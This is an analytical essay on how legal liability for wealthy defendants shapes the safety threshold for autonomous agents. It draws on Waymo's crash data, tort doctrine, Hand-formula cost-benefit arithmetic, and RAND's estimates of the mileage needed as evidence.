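# Deep-pocket liability and the safety bar for autonomous AI agents

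## What a safety bar is and who pays when an agent causes harm

An autonomous agent is an AI system that acts in the world without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis and software agents that pay a firm's invoices or edit its databases. Such agents make errors, some of which hurt people. The safety bar is the highest rate of harmful errors at which an agent may operate, or at which the company running it chooses to operate it. Deep-pocket liability is the legal exposure of a defendant who can pay a large judgment, usually a company or its insurer. A company that expects to pay for its agent's errors has a reason to hold the agent back until it makes fewer of them. People disagree about how strong that reason is and whether it leads companies to set a bar that suits everyone else.

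On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had climbed out of a car in stopped traffic and crossed quickly in front of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, gives the taxi's speed before braking as 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone and lists the girl's injuries as minor.

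Now suppose that a pedestrian in the same place had been hurt far worse, with losses of $400,000, and that nobody disputed who was at fault. If the car belonged to a private driver with the smallest standard policy, the insurer would owe $30,000, the minimum cover per injured person in the California Department of Insurance's *Auto Insurance* (2025). The other $370,000 would have to come from the driver's savings and wages, and many drivers have far less than that. A company that wants to put driverless cars on California's roads has to show that it can pay far more. One accepted proof is a bond, and the state's form for it, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Surety Bond* (2021), is for $5 million. The company's own assets are also available to cover the claim, so the pedestrian collects the whole $400,000. For each dollar of harm, a driver with no savings and a minimum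 policy pays seven and a half cents through the insurer, and the taxi company pays a dollar. Drivers are also careful because they could be hurt themselves, among other reasons, whereas a company can lose only its money and its business.

### The two parts of a safety bar

People who argue about how safe an agent should be are often arguing about different things. One is the starting threshold, the highest error rate at which an agent may begin work. The sensible comparison there is with what happens if the agent isn't deployed, which for a self-driving taxi usually means human drivers carrying the same passengers. The other is further care, or how much more to spend on safety once the agent is at work. Here the comparison is between the current agent and the same agent with one more precaution.

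A company can be careless even if its driverless cars clear the starting threshold. Suppose human drivers injure ten people over a given distance and a driverless fleet injures six, at $400,000 an injury. The fleet clears the threshold because it is safer than human drivers. But if a $500,000 software fix would prevent two of the six injuries, it would save $800,000 of harm, and a company that skips it is careless. A $3 million set of sensors that prevents the same two injuries is not worth buying. Conversely, a fleet that has every worthwhile precaution and still injures twelve people ought to stay off the road, unless it brings some other large benefit.

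### The law of accidents in outline

Tort law lets an injured person make whoever wrongfully caused the injury pay for it. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

The usual claim after a car accident is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists what the plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove: that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by that breach caused a real injury. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and normally one that the defendant could have foreseen. Most disputes are over breach. Talley's *Automatorts* (2019) adopts a useful definition of due care from the economics of law, under which a precaution is due if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its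 cost. This is the same test given above for further care. A negligence suit starts from one accident and a precaution that might have avoided it, so it bears on the starting threshold only indirectly.

The Santa Monica crash shows how such a dispute might run. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching note for business-law students, reports Waymo's account of the crash. Waymo says the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's modeling, a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, they are a good answer to the charge that the taxi reacted badly, but a weaker answer to the charge that a careful driver would have been going slower than 17 mph past a line of cars dropping children at school. The investigation was still open when the NTSB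 published its account.

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence while they are doing its work, however carefully it hired and trained them. If a courier negligently hits someone while making deliveries, the victim can sue the courier's company, but ordinarily not if the courier was on a weekend trip. The rule lets people injured by low-paid workers seek compensation from a defendant with money. A driverless taxi has no employee at the wheel, and what courts should treat as the equivalent is a large, separate question.

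Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The main form relevant here is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product. The plaintiff still has to show a defect, which can be hard. Villasenor's 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, illustrates the kinds of defect with driverless cars. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as when one car leaves the factory with a flawed prototype of the braking software. A design defect affects every car of the model. Courts often apply a risk-utility test to identify one, asking whether an alternative design would have reduced the danger without impairing the product or adding unreasonably to its cost. Because this test weighs costs against benefits, a design defect claim can end up much like a negligence claim. A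 manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn users of a risk.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering, though nobody can price pain and suffering exactly. If the defendant's conduct was especially bad, the court may add punitive damages to punish and deter.

The plaintiff's own carelessness reduces the award. Under comparative fault, a pedestrian with $400,000 of losses who was 40 percent to blame collects $240,000. California and New York apply this rule however large the plaintiff's share of the blame. Most states reduce the award the same way but allow no recovery once that share passes a limit, usually around half. A few states, including Alabama and Virginia, still award nothing to a plaintiff who was negligent at all.

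Several defendants may also share fault, and then it matters a great deal which of them has money. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any one of them. Suppose a jury puts 90 percent of the blame for a $400,000 injury on a penniless motorist and 10 percent on a taxi company. The company can end up paying all $400,000, because it has a right to recover $360,000 from the motorist but the motorist cannot pay. States differ on how far they allow this. A San Francisco cyclist's suit against Waymo and Alphabet involves several parties who might share fault. Her law firm, Bay Area Bicycle Law, alleges that in February 2025 a passenger in a stopped Waymo opened a door into her path in a bike lane and that a second Waymo then struck her. The suit asks for punitive damages.

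The tendency to hold the richer defendant liable is partly deliberate and doesn't come only from jurors' feelings. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts have given for strict product liability is that a business can often bear a loss or insure against it more easily than the injured consumer can.

Software agents fit the scheme less well. Waymo both develops and operates its driving system, but a bank may well run an agent that another company built, so a harmed customer has both a developer and a deployer as possible defendants. An agent that wires money to the wrong account causes financial rather than physical harm, and courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses. California's $5 million requirement applies to vehicle makers, so it would not help someone whose database an agent deleted.

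### From injury to verdict

Most injured people never consult a lawyer. RAND researchers surveyed more than 17,000 American adults to find those who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26 percent of the sufferers blamed somebody else, 7 percent sought compensation, and roughly 2 percent sued, according to Ellen Bublick's 2025 review of the work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. These figures probably understate how often people make a claim after a car hits them, because the researchers counted illnesses along with injuries. Among those who blamed someone for an extremely serious condition, however, 93 percent sought compensation.

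Injured people may also struggle to find a lawyer. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, often about a third, so they decline cases that would pay too little for the work involved. In the RAND survey, they turned away 53 percent of the people who approached them. At a one-third share, a lawyer could earn about $10,000 from a badly hurt pedestrian's case if the only source of money is a $30,000 insurance policy, but more than $130,000 if the pedestrian has a $400,000 claim against a taxi company.

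A lawyer who takes the case sends a demand to the driver's insurer, or to the company if it insures itself, and the recipient estimates what a trial would cost. If the defendant has an even chance of losing $400,000 and would pay $60,000 in legal fees either way, it is better off settling for anything under $260,000 than going to trial. A plaintiff who sees the same odds and would pay $40,000 in costs is better off accepting anything over $160,000. Both sides therefore gain from a settlement between those amounts, and they usually reach one. Half of the motor-vehicle suits filed in federal courts from 2014 to 2023 settled and 7 percent ended in a judgment, according to *Estimating The Value of Increased Litigation* (2025), a report by the insurer-funded Insurance Research Council.

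The great majority of such suits go to state courts, where juries decide very few of them. *How Low Can They Go?*, a compilation of court statistics by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, reports that juries resolved between zero and 2.3 percent of tort cases in 2024, depending on the state. The official figures on trial outcomes are old. *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen 2009) found that plaintiffs won about half of all tort trials and 64 percent of those over car accidents. The median award to winning plaintiffs in car cases was $15,000, and courts awarded punitive damages in only 3 percent of the tort trials that plaintiffs won. A verdict like the one a Florida jury returned against Tesla in 2025 is far outside that pattern, but it still affects cases that never reach a jury, because both sides negotiate based on what they think a jury would do.

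### What might fix the bar, and what "deep pocket" means

Before deploying an agent, a company has to decide whether the agent makes few enough errors. It might set a risk-based bar by comparing the harm, cost and benefit to everyone affected with and without the agent. If it instead weighs only its own expected legal payments against its own gains, the bar is liability-based.

A regulator may make part of the decision for the company. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of an ordinary driverless car to complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads before it can get a deployment permit. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The mileage requirement measures experience but doesn't limit crashes, so much depends on how the department's reviewers assess the safety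 case. The same rules require proof that the company can pay court judgments.

A gruesome crash can also damage a company's reputation, scaring off passengers and turning a city council against the company. The lost business may cost far more than any damages the victim could seek.

These pressures can all operate at once, and the strictest one sets the safety bar. If a company's lawyers would accept eight injuries per ten million miles, the regulator would permit six, and the executives who worry about the brand would accept only three, the company's limit is three. A moderate change in liability law would not change that limit. Risk analysis affects the bar only when a company or a regulator adopts its result, but it is still the standard for judging whether the bar is too high or too low.

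People use the phrase "deep pocket" for three different claims about how a defendant's money affects a case. Money may bring more suits, since lawyers take cases against a company that they would refuse against a driver with minimum insurance. It may bring higher settlements, since the bargaining isn't limited by a small insurance policy and the plaintiff can collect what a jury might award. And it may bring harsher verdicts, if jurors find fault more readily or award more for the same injury. They might do that because the defendant is rich (a wealth effect) or because it is a company and not a person (an identity effect). Researchers have tried to separate these two effects in experiments on jurors and judges.

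These effects multiply. A taxi company that faced claims twice as often as private drivers do, and paid three times as much per claim, would pay six times as much per injury, even without any hostility from jurors. Those higher payments are not necessarily excessive, because more suits and higher settlements may only bring them closer to the harm the company's cars cause. The driver with the $30,000 policy pays far less than the harm he causes. Harsher verdicts, however, can push the company's payments above the harm its cars cause.

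## Setting the bar by risk analysis

A risk-based bar does not depend on who pays. The pedestrian with $400,000 of losses is hurt just as badly whether she collects all of it or only $30,000. Whoever sets the bar has to choose what to compare the agent with, decide which further precautions are worth their cost, and collect enough evidence to show that the agent meets the bar. Collecting evidence takes time, so the analysis also has to count the injuries human drivers cause in the meantime.

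### Which human to compare with

The average human driver is the easiest baseline because it can be calculated from police crash records and traffic counts. Human drivers are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where Waymo's taxis operate, according to Waymo's safety data page. This average includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone.

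A stricter baseline is a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo's engineers call this driver "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Nobody knows this driver's crash rate per mile, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, and the same person can be attentive and distracted on a single trip. So the engineers use the alert driver in simulations of particular crashes and near misses. Waymo's claim that a human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph came from a model of this kind.

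Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The phrase "careful and competent" echoes the British legal test for careless driving. It describes how people ought to drive, and no police database has a crash rate for drivers who meet that standard.

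The choice of benchmark can decide whether a fleet may start at all. Suppose, with invented shares, that impaired and distracted driving makes up 10 percent of human miles but 40 percent of injury crashes. Alert drivers then account for 90 percent of the miles and 60 percent of the crashes, so their rate is 3.77 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 3 would be safer than the average driver, whose rate is 3.77, but not safer than the alert one. A careful and competent driver would presumably have an even lower rate than the alert group, because many sober, attentive people speed.

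The average driver is usually the right starting threshold. Keeping that fleet off the road leaves passengers with the existing mix of drivers, not just alert ones, and results in 0.77 more injury crashes per million miles. Streetsblog SF (2026), a news site that favors walking, cycling and transit, calls the human bar "way too low" in a headline. That is hard to dispute as a view of how safe streets should be, but it better supports demanding further care from a fleet already operating than keeping a safer-than-average fleet off the road.

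The average driver isn't always the real alternative, though. Many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have called an Uber, whose drivers may be better or worse than average. Chen and Shladover compared Uber drivers with driverless cars in San Francisco in 2024, according to the evidence review in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers cover a wide range of crash outcomes.

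Some taxi miles don't replace human-driven miles, because other passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home and the taxis also drive empty between fares. Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so it reduces injury crashes as long as it drives fewer than about 5.6 miles (3.77 ÷ 0.67) for each human-driven mile it replaces. Waymo puts the break-even point at an increase of more than 80 percent in total driving, but that calculation is wrong, because even a 1 percent increase would add crashes if the taxis replaced no human driving.

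Whichever human driver the analyst picks as the benchmark, the human and driverless crash rates have to be in the same units. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100. A driverless fleet's crash rate is the number of crashes its vehicles are in divided by the miles they drive, so the comparable human rate is one per 100 miles. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so an analyst who uses the number of crashes per mile for humans makes them look almost twice as safe as they are.

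### Baselines for office work

A software agent that replaces a clerk should be compared with a clerk, but few employers know their clerks' error rate. Public benefits agencies are an exception. American states re-check a random sample of food-stamp cases every year, and the US Department of Agriculture put the payment error rate for fiscal year 2024 at 10.93 percent, including both overpayments and underpayments. That figure counts applicants' mistakes as well as caseworkers', so it overstates the caseworkers' error rate.

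The human error rate is unknown for much other office work. A company may track how fast its support staff answer and how customers rate them without checking how much of their advice was wrong. Accidental database deletions are discovered one at a time, and nobody counts the times an employee could have deleted a database but didn't. An employer can fill some of these gaps by running the agent on a random sample of past cases and asking reviewers to grade the human and agent answers without knowing which are which.

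Counting errors can still mislead, because clerks and agents may make different kinds. Suppose a clerk who handles 10,000 invoices makes 50 mistakes that cost $200 each to fix, for a total of $10,000. An agent makes 20 such mistakes, costing $4,000, but also has a one-in-four chance of paying $50,000 to a fraudster. Its expected cost is $16,500, which is higher than the clerk's even though it makes fewer errors. The firm might still gain if the agent saves more than $6,500 in wages. A risk-based bar includes that saving, but it also includes the loss to any customer whose money went to the fraudster.

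### How much care is worth buying

Once an agent clears the starting threshold, the test for further care is the Hand formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. How courts apply the formula to machines is a legal question, but anyone setting a safety bar can use the arithmetic.

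Economists apply risk analysis to one increment of safety spending at a time. Suppose a fleet would injure ten people a year without special precautions, with each injury costing $400,000, and its owner can buy safety in blocks of $1 million.

| Yearly safety spending | Injuries | Harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $1 million | 5 | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
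| $2 million | 2 | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |
| $3 million | 1 | $0.4 million | $3.4 million |

The second million is worth spending because it prevents three injuries, or $1.2 million of harm, but the third isn't, because it prevents only one injury, or $400,000 of harm. Someone who judged the whole $3 million package at once would approve it because it prevents $3.6 million of harm, even though the last million costs $600,000 more than the harm it prevents. If spending can vary continuously, the best level is where one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

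The answer depends heavily on L. If each injury were valued at $1.2 million, the owner should buy the third block too. L is much higher for deaths. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses.

B includes the harm a precaution causes as well as what the company spends on it. A precaution that makes rides slower or more expensive sends some passengers back to human drivers. By Waymo's figures, every million miles that shift back add 3.1 injury crashes, and the precaution does net good only if its benefits outweigh them.

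For software agents, the most obvious precaution is human approval. Suppose a review costs $5 and would catch a wrong payment that occurs once in 2,000 transactions. The expected loss without review is $25 on a $50,000 payment, which justifies the review, but only $1 on a $2,000 payment, which does not. The break-even is $10,000, so a firm should let the agent make smaller payments alone and have a person check larger ones.

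### How much evidence it takes

Deaths are the harm people care about most, but they are so rare per mile that they are also the hardest to measure. In its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, RAND calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven.

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, which is 0.0000000109 at the human rate. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through N miles is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. If a fleet is really as deadly as human drivers, a long run without a death would be a fluke. To have 95 percent confidence that it isn't a fluke, its probability must be no more than 5 percent:

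(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). For a very small p this is almost exactly 3 ÷ p, which gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article for engineers published when the RAND report came out, explained that every one of those miles has to be free of failures. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives only about 4 million miles.

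A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average. A fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause 2.4 on average and has only a 9 percent chance of causing none. Even a fleet that is 80 percent safer has about a 55 percent chance of causing none. After a single death, the mileage needed to pass rises to about 435 million.

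Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes far longer than showing that it is as safe. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 55 people and the safer fleet about 44, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that such models use a bell-curve approximation that fails when there are few crashes. The approximation is reasonable with 44 deaths. But for a fleet that is 80 percent safer, the same formula gives 78 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

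The calculation also assumes that the fleet's risk stays the same from mile to mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, Phil Koopman, an engineer specializing in driverless-car safety, called the RAND work dated and pointed to later research on the limits of such calculations. One limit is that developers keep changing the software, and miles from an old version count fully toward the new one only if the update made nothing worse. Waymo pools all its versions, arguing that its recent miles outweigh its early ones.

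Software agents can build up a record much faster. By the same "three divided by p" rule, 3,000 error-free trials support an error rate below one in 1,000, and a company might run those in an afternoon. But the trials have to be independent and resemble the real work. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format may misread all 400 of that supplier's invoices, and a test set without any of them won't reveal the problem.

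### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. Human drivers at the national rate in RAND's report would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone, so it groups deaths with serious injuries.

Waymo (2026) announced the newest comparison on September 24, covering Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its own crash data from federally required reports and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo's taxis drive most.

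| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, which is the main source of statistical uncertainty because human drivers have covered so many more miles. They don't account for the possibility that the baseline was badly chosen.

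The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had.

A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, and the best check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American auto insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included crashes in which an airbag deployed and excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes across all companies met this standard, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself.

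Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. Because there were so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59 to 75 percent for that reduction. Deciding which crashes count as police-reportable also takes judgment, and a stricter reader would have counted fewer of Waymo's. For injury crashes, however, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

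Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies a good deal by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog SF suggests the 35 percent figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small, and Waymo's later figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

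Unreported crashes are another weak point in the human baseline. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent lower.

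The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports another problem, which is that driverless cars often travel empty, leaving fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out that empty trips explain some of the fall in injury crashes.

The gaps in the evidence matter more. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The human figures also don't adjust for time of day. The reductions support more taxis on similar streets, but they are weak evidence about a snowy highway and no evidence about another company's cars. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless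 mileage.

On the roads Waymo covers, the choice of human baseline hardly affects whether it counts as safer than human drivers. If alert drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. The choice would matter a great deal for a fleet that was 10 or 20 percent better than average, because its injury rate would be higher than that of those alert drivers.

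Further care might be worthwhile in preventing rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected at human rates. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell much further below the human rate, with 15 compared with an expected 404. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often. A court would probably blame most of the crashes in this second group on the driver behind. A risk-based bar counts them anyway, so Waymo ought to adopt smoother braking if it would cheaply prevent some of them.

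### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are another measure, and one more directly related to who pays. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo et al.) counted claims that other people made against the vehicle's insurance. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, property-damage claims were 76 percent less frequent than for human drivers from the same zip codes, and there were no bodily-injury claims.

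*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that a successor study, which extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles, found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers generally. Against people driving recent cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. The 92 percent figure is based on only two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. With so few claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent.

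One advantage of using claims is that an injured person who wants money has a reason to come forward. But claims also depend on whether suing is worthwhile. If people are more willing to claim against a rich company than against a private driver, the studies understate how much safer Waymo's driving is. On the other hand, serious injury claims can take years to develop.

Noah Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, is asking for credible data on how often claims arise, what they cost, who caused them and what repairs cost. Its members need this data before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. A low claim rate alone isn't enough, because one catastrophic injury can cost more than hundreds of minor repairs.

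### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence or a better agent also harms people. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND simulated American road deaths under different rules for admitting driverless cars. The most permissive rule allowed wide use once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while the stricter rules required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves varied how quickly the cars spread and improved, then added up the deaths.

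The permissive rule saved more lives in nearly all the short-term cases. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra described waiting for flawless cars as "the perfect being the enemy of the good."

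Much of this follows from the set-up. If a car is 10 percent safer than the driver it replaces, replacing drivers saves lives from the first day. Waiting can save more lives only if early deployment slows later progress, for instance because a bad crash turns the public against the technology. It is harder to know that the car really is 10 percent safer. By RAND's own method, it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show a difference that size in deaths. A regulator who adopted the permissive rule would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and the developer's safety case, and might approve a fleet that was less safe than human drivers.

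In 2017, Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment. Yet Waymo's injury crash rate was already about 80 percent below the human benchmark after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny distance by national standards. Waymo achieved this with test drivers, simulation and a small fleet. This weakens the argument that a developer must put mediocre cars on the road in large numbers to learn from them. The wait may still have done harm, since nobody knows whether a car 10 percent safer than human drivers was ready years earlier.

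The numbers of lives were also far too large for any fleet so far, because they were based on driverless cars taking over much of the country's driving, which totals about 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's cars have driven less than 0.01 percent of that distance since the company began. For now, the number of driverless cars limits the benefit much more than whether the reduction is 80 or 90 percent.

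Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026). If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would drive a billion miles annually. If those miles replaced human driving on similar streets and crash rates stayed at current levels, the fleet would prevent about 3,100 injury crashes a year, some 200 of them involving serious injury or death. It would still have about 670 injury crashes of its own each year. Even if Waymo could eliminate all of those by holding the whole fleet back for a year, it would take more than four and a half years of driving to make up for the injury crashes that the fleet would have prevented during the delay.

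The same calculation can favor waiting. If an agent is worse than what it replaces, each month of delay prevents harm. Early use of a software agent may save only a little in wages, while an error could empty a customer's account. In that case, a two-month trial in which a person approves each payment costs little and may prevent a large loss.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that few people would be satisfied with "slightly better than a human". In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of today's.

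Requiring autonomous cars to be five times as safe as human drivers would set the bar at about 0.75 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, which Waymo's fleet meets with a rate of 0.67. Requiring them to be a hundred times as safe would lower the bar to 0.04, which the fleet misses by a wide margin.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants. It traces people's demands for very safe self-driving cars partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to their belief that they drive better than average. Someone who is a far better driver than most has good reason to want a car to be very safe before letting it drive. But most people can't be in that position, and an excellent driver's preference is no reason to stop a worse driver, or a passenger who doesn't drive, from using the car.

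Some of the public's concerns belong in a risk analysis. A software flaw, unlike a bad driver, can affect thousands of cars on the same day, so the analysis should estimate that risk. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, and they would have a strong complaint if the cars protected passengers at their expense. Waymo's record suggests the opposite, with 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the benchmark. The analysis should also count fear as a harm if it keeps people from crossing the street.

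None of this justifies a blanket fivefold safety requirement. A fleet with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would fail that test, and banning it would cause about 2.3 more injury crashes for every million miles driven by average human drivers instead. The surveys are more useful for forecasting demand. If people won't ride in a car that is twice as safe as a human driver, allowing it on the road will prevent few injuries, and a company may have to offer a safer one to attract passengers.

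## How the law judges the same error by a person and by a machine

A risk-based safety bar applies to a whole fleet, but a court usually decides who pays for one injury. Its decision can depend on whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

Suppose a car is heading west late on a winter afternoon. A pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk, but the low sun hides her and the car brakes too late. Her losses are $400,000. In one version of the crash a person is driving, and in the other the car drives itself.

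### The driver who could not see

A jury would ask whether the person drove as a reasonably careful driver would have in the same conditions. Glare alone is a poor excuse, because a careful driver who can't see slows down. If he kept going at 25 mph, he would probably lose. Suppose instead he had lowered the visor, slowed to 15 mph and watched the crosswalk, and still saw her half a second too late. The jury could well decide he took reasonable care, and then neither he nor his insurer would owe her anything.

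The legal test for a person's error allows for the limits of human eyes and reflexes. Nobody can redesign them, so the plaintiff's lawyer can't argue that the defendant should have had better ones.

### The same crash as a design defect

If the driverless car also slowed to 15 mph and its camera also detected her half a second too late, her lawyer could challenge the engineers' choice of camera. They made that choice long before the crash, with time to compare alternatives. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, expect design defects to matter more for driverless cars than manufacturing defects or missing warnings.

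Under the risk-utility test, a close relative of the Hand formula, her lawyer must identify a reasonable, safer alternative design. Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 of these cars on the road, and glare will cause five such injuries over their lifetimes. A second kind of sensor, unaffected by glare, would prevent four of the five injuries, or $1.6 million of harm. At $1,000 a car, the sensors would cost $1 million, so the design without them is defective. The manufacturer owes the pedestrian $400,000 for an error for which a careful human driver would owe nothing.

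If the sensors cost $3,000 a car, or $3 million in all, the car passes the risk-utility test. It may still fail the consumer-expectation test, which requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors may feel that a car sold as able to drive itself should not hit someone on a crosswalk in daylight, whatever the sensors cost. Marchant and Lindor report that this test is losing favor in many states and that lawyers generally consider it a poor fit for technical evidence. California still allows plaintiffs to use it, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the state's supreme court confined it to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a camera's failure in sunlight is one of them.

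In 2018, the same problem arose with darkness instead of glare. A self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road at night. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the human operator was watching a television show on her phone. The safer alternative design was to leave the automatic braking on. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives, so no jury compared the two standards.

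### One design choice, many trials

A verdict that one person drove carelessly in sun glare doesn't affect the next driver's case. In a fleet, every car has the same camera and software, so each glare crash gives another plaintiff a chance to challenge the same decision. If each jury has a 30 percent chance of finding a defect, the manufacturer has about a 3 percent chance of winning ten trials in a row. A win doesn't bind later plaintiffs, who were not parties to the case and can argue the point again. But if the manufacturer loses, some courts can stop it from contesting the same defect in later cases.

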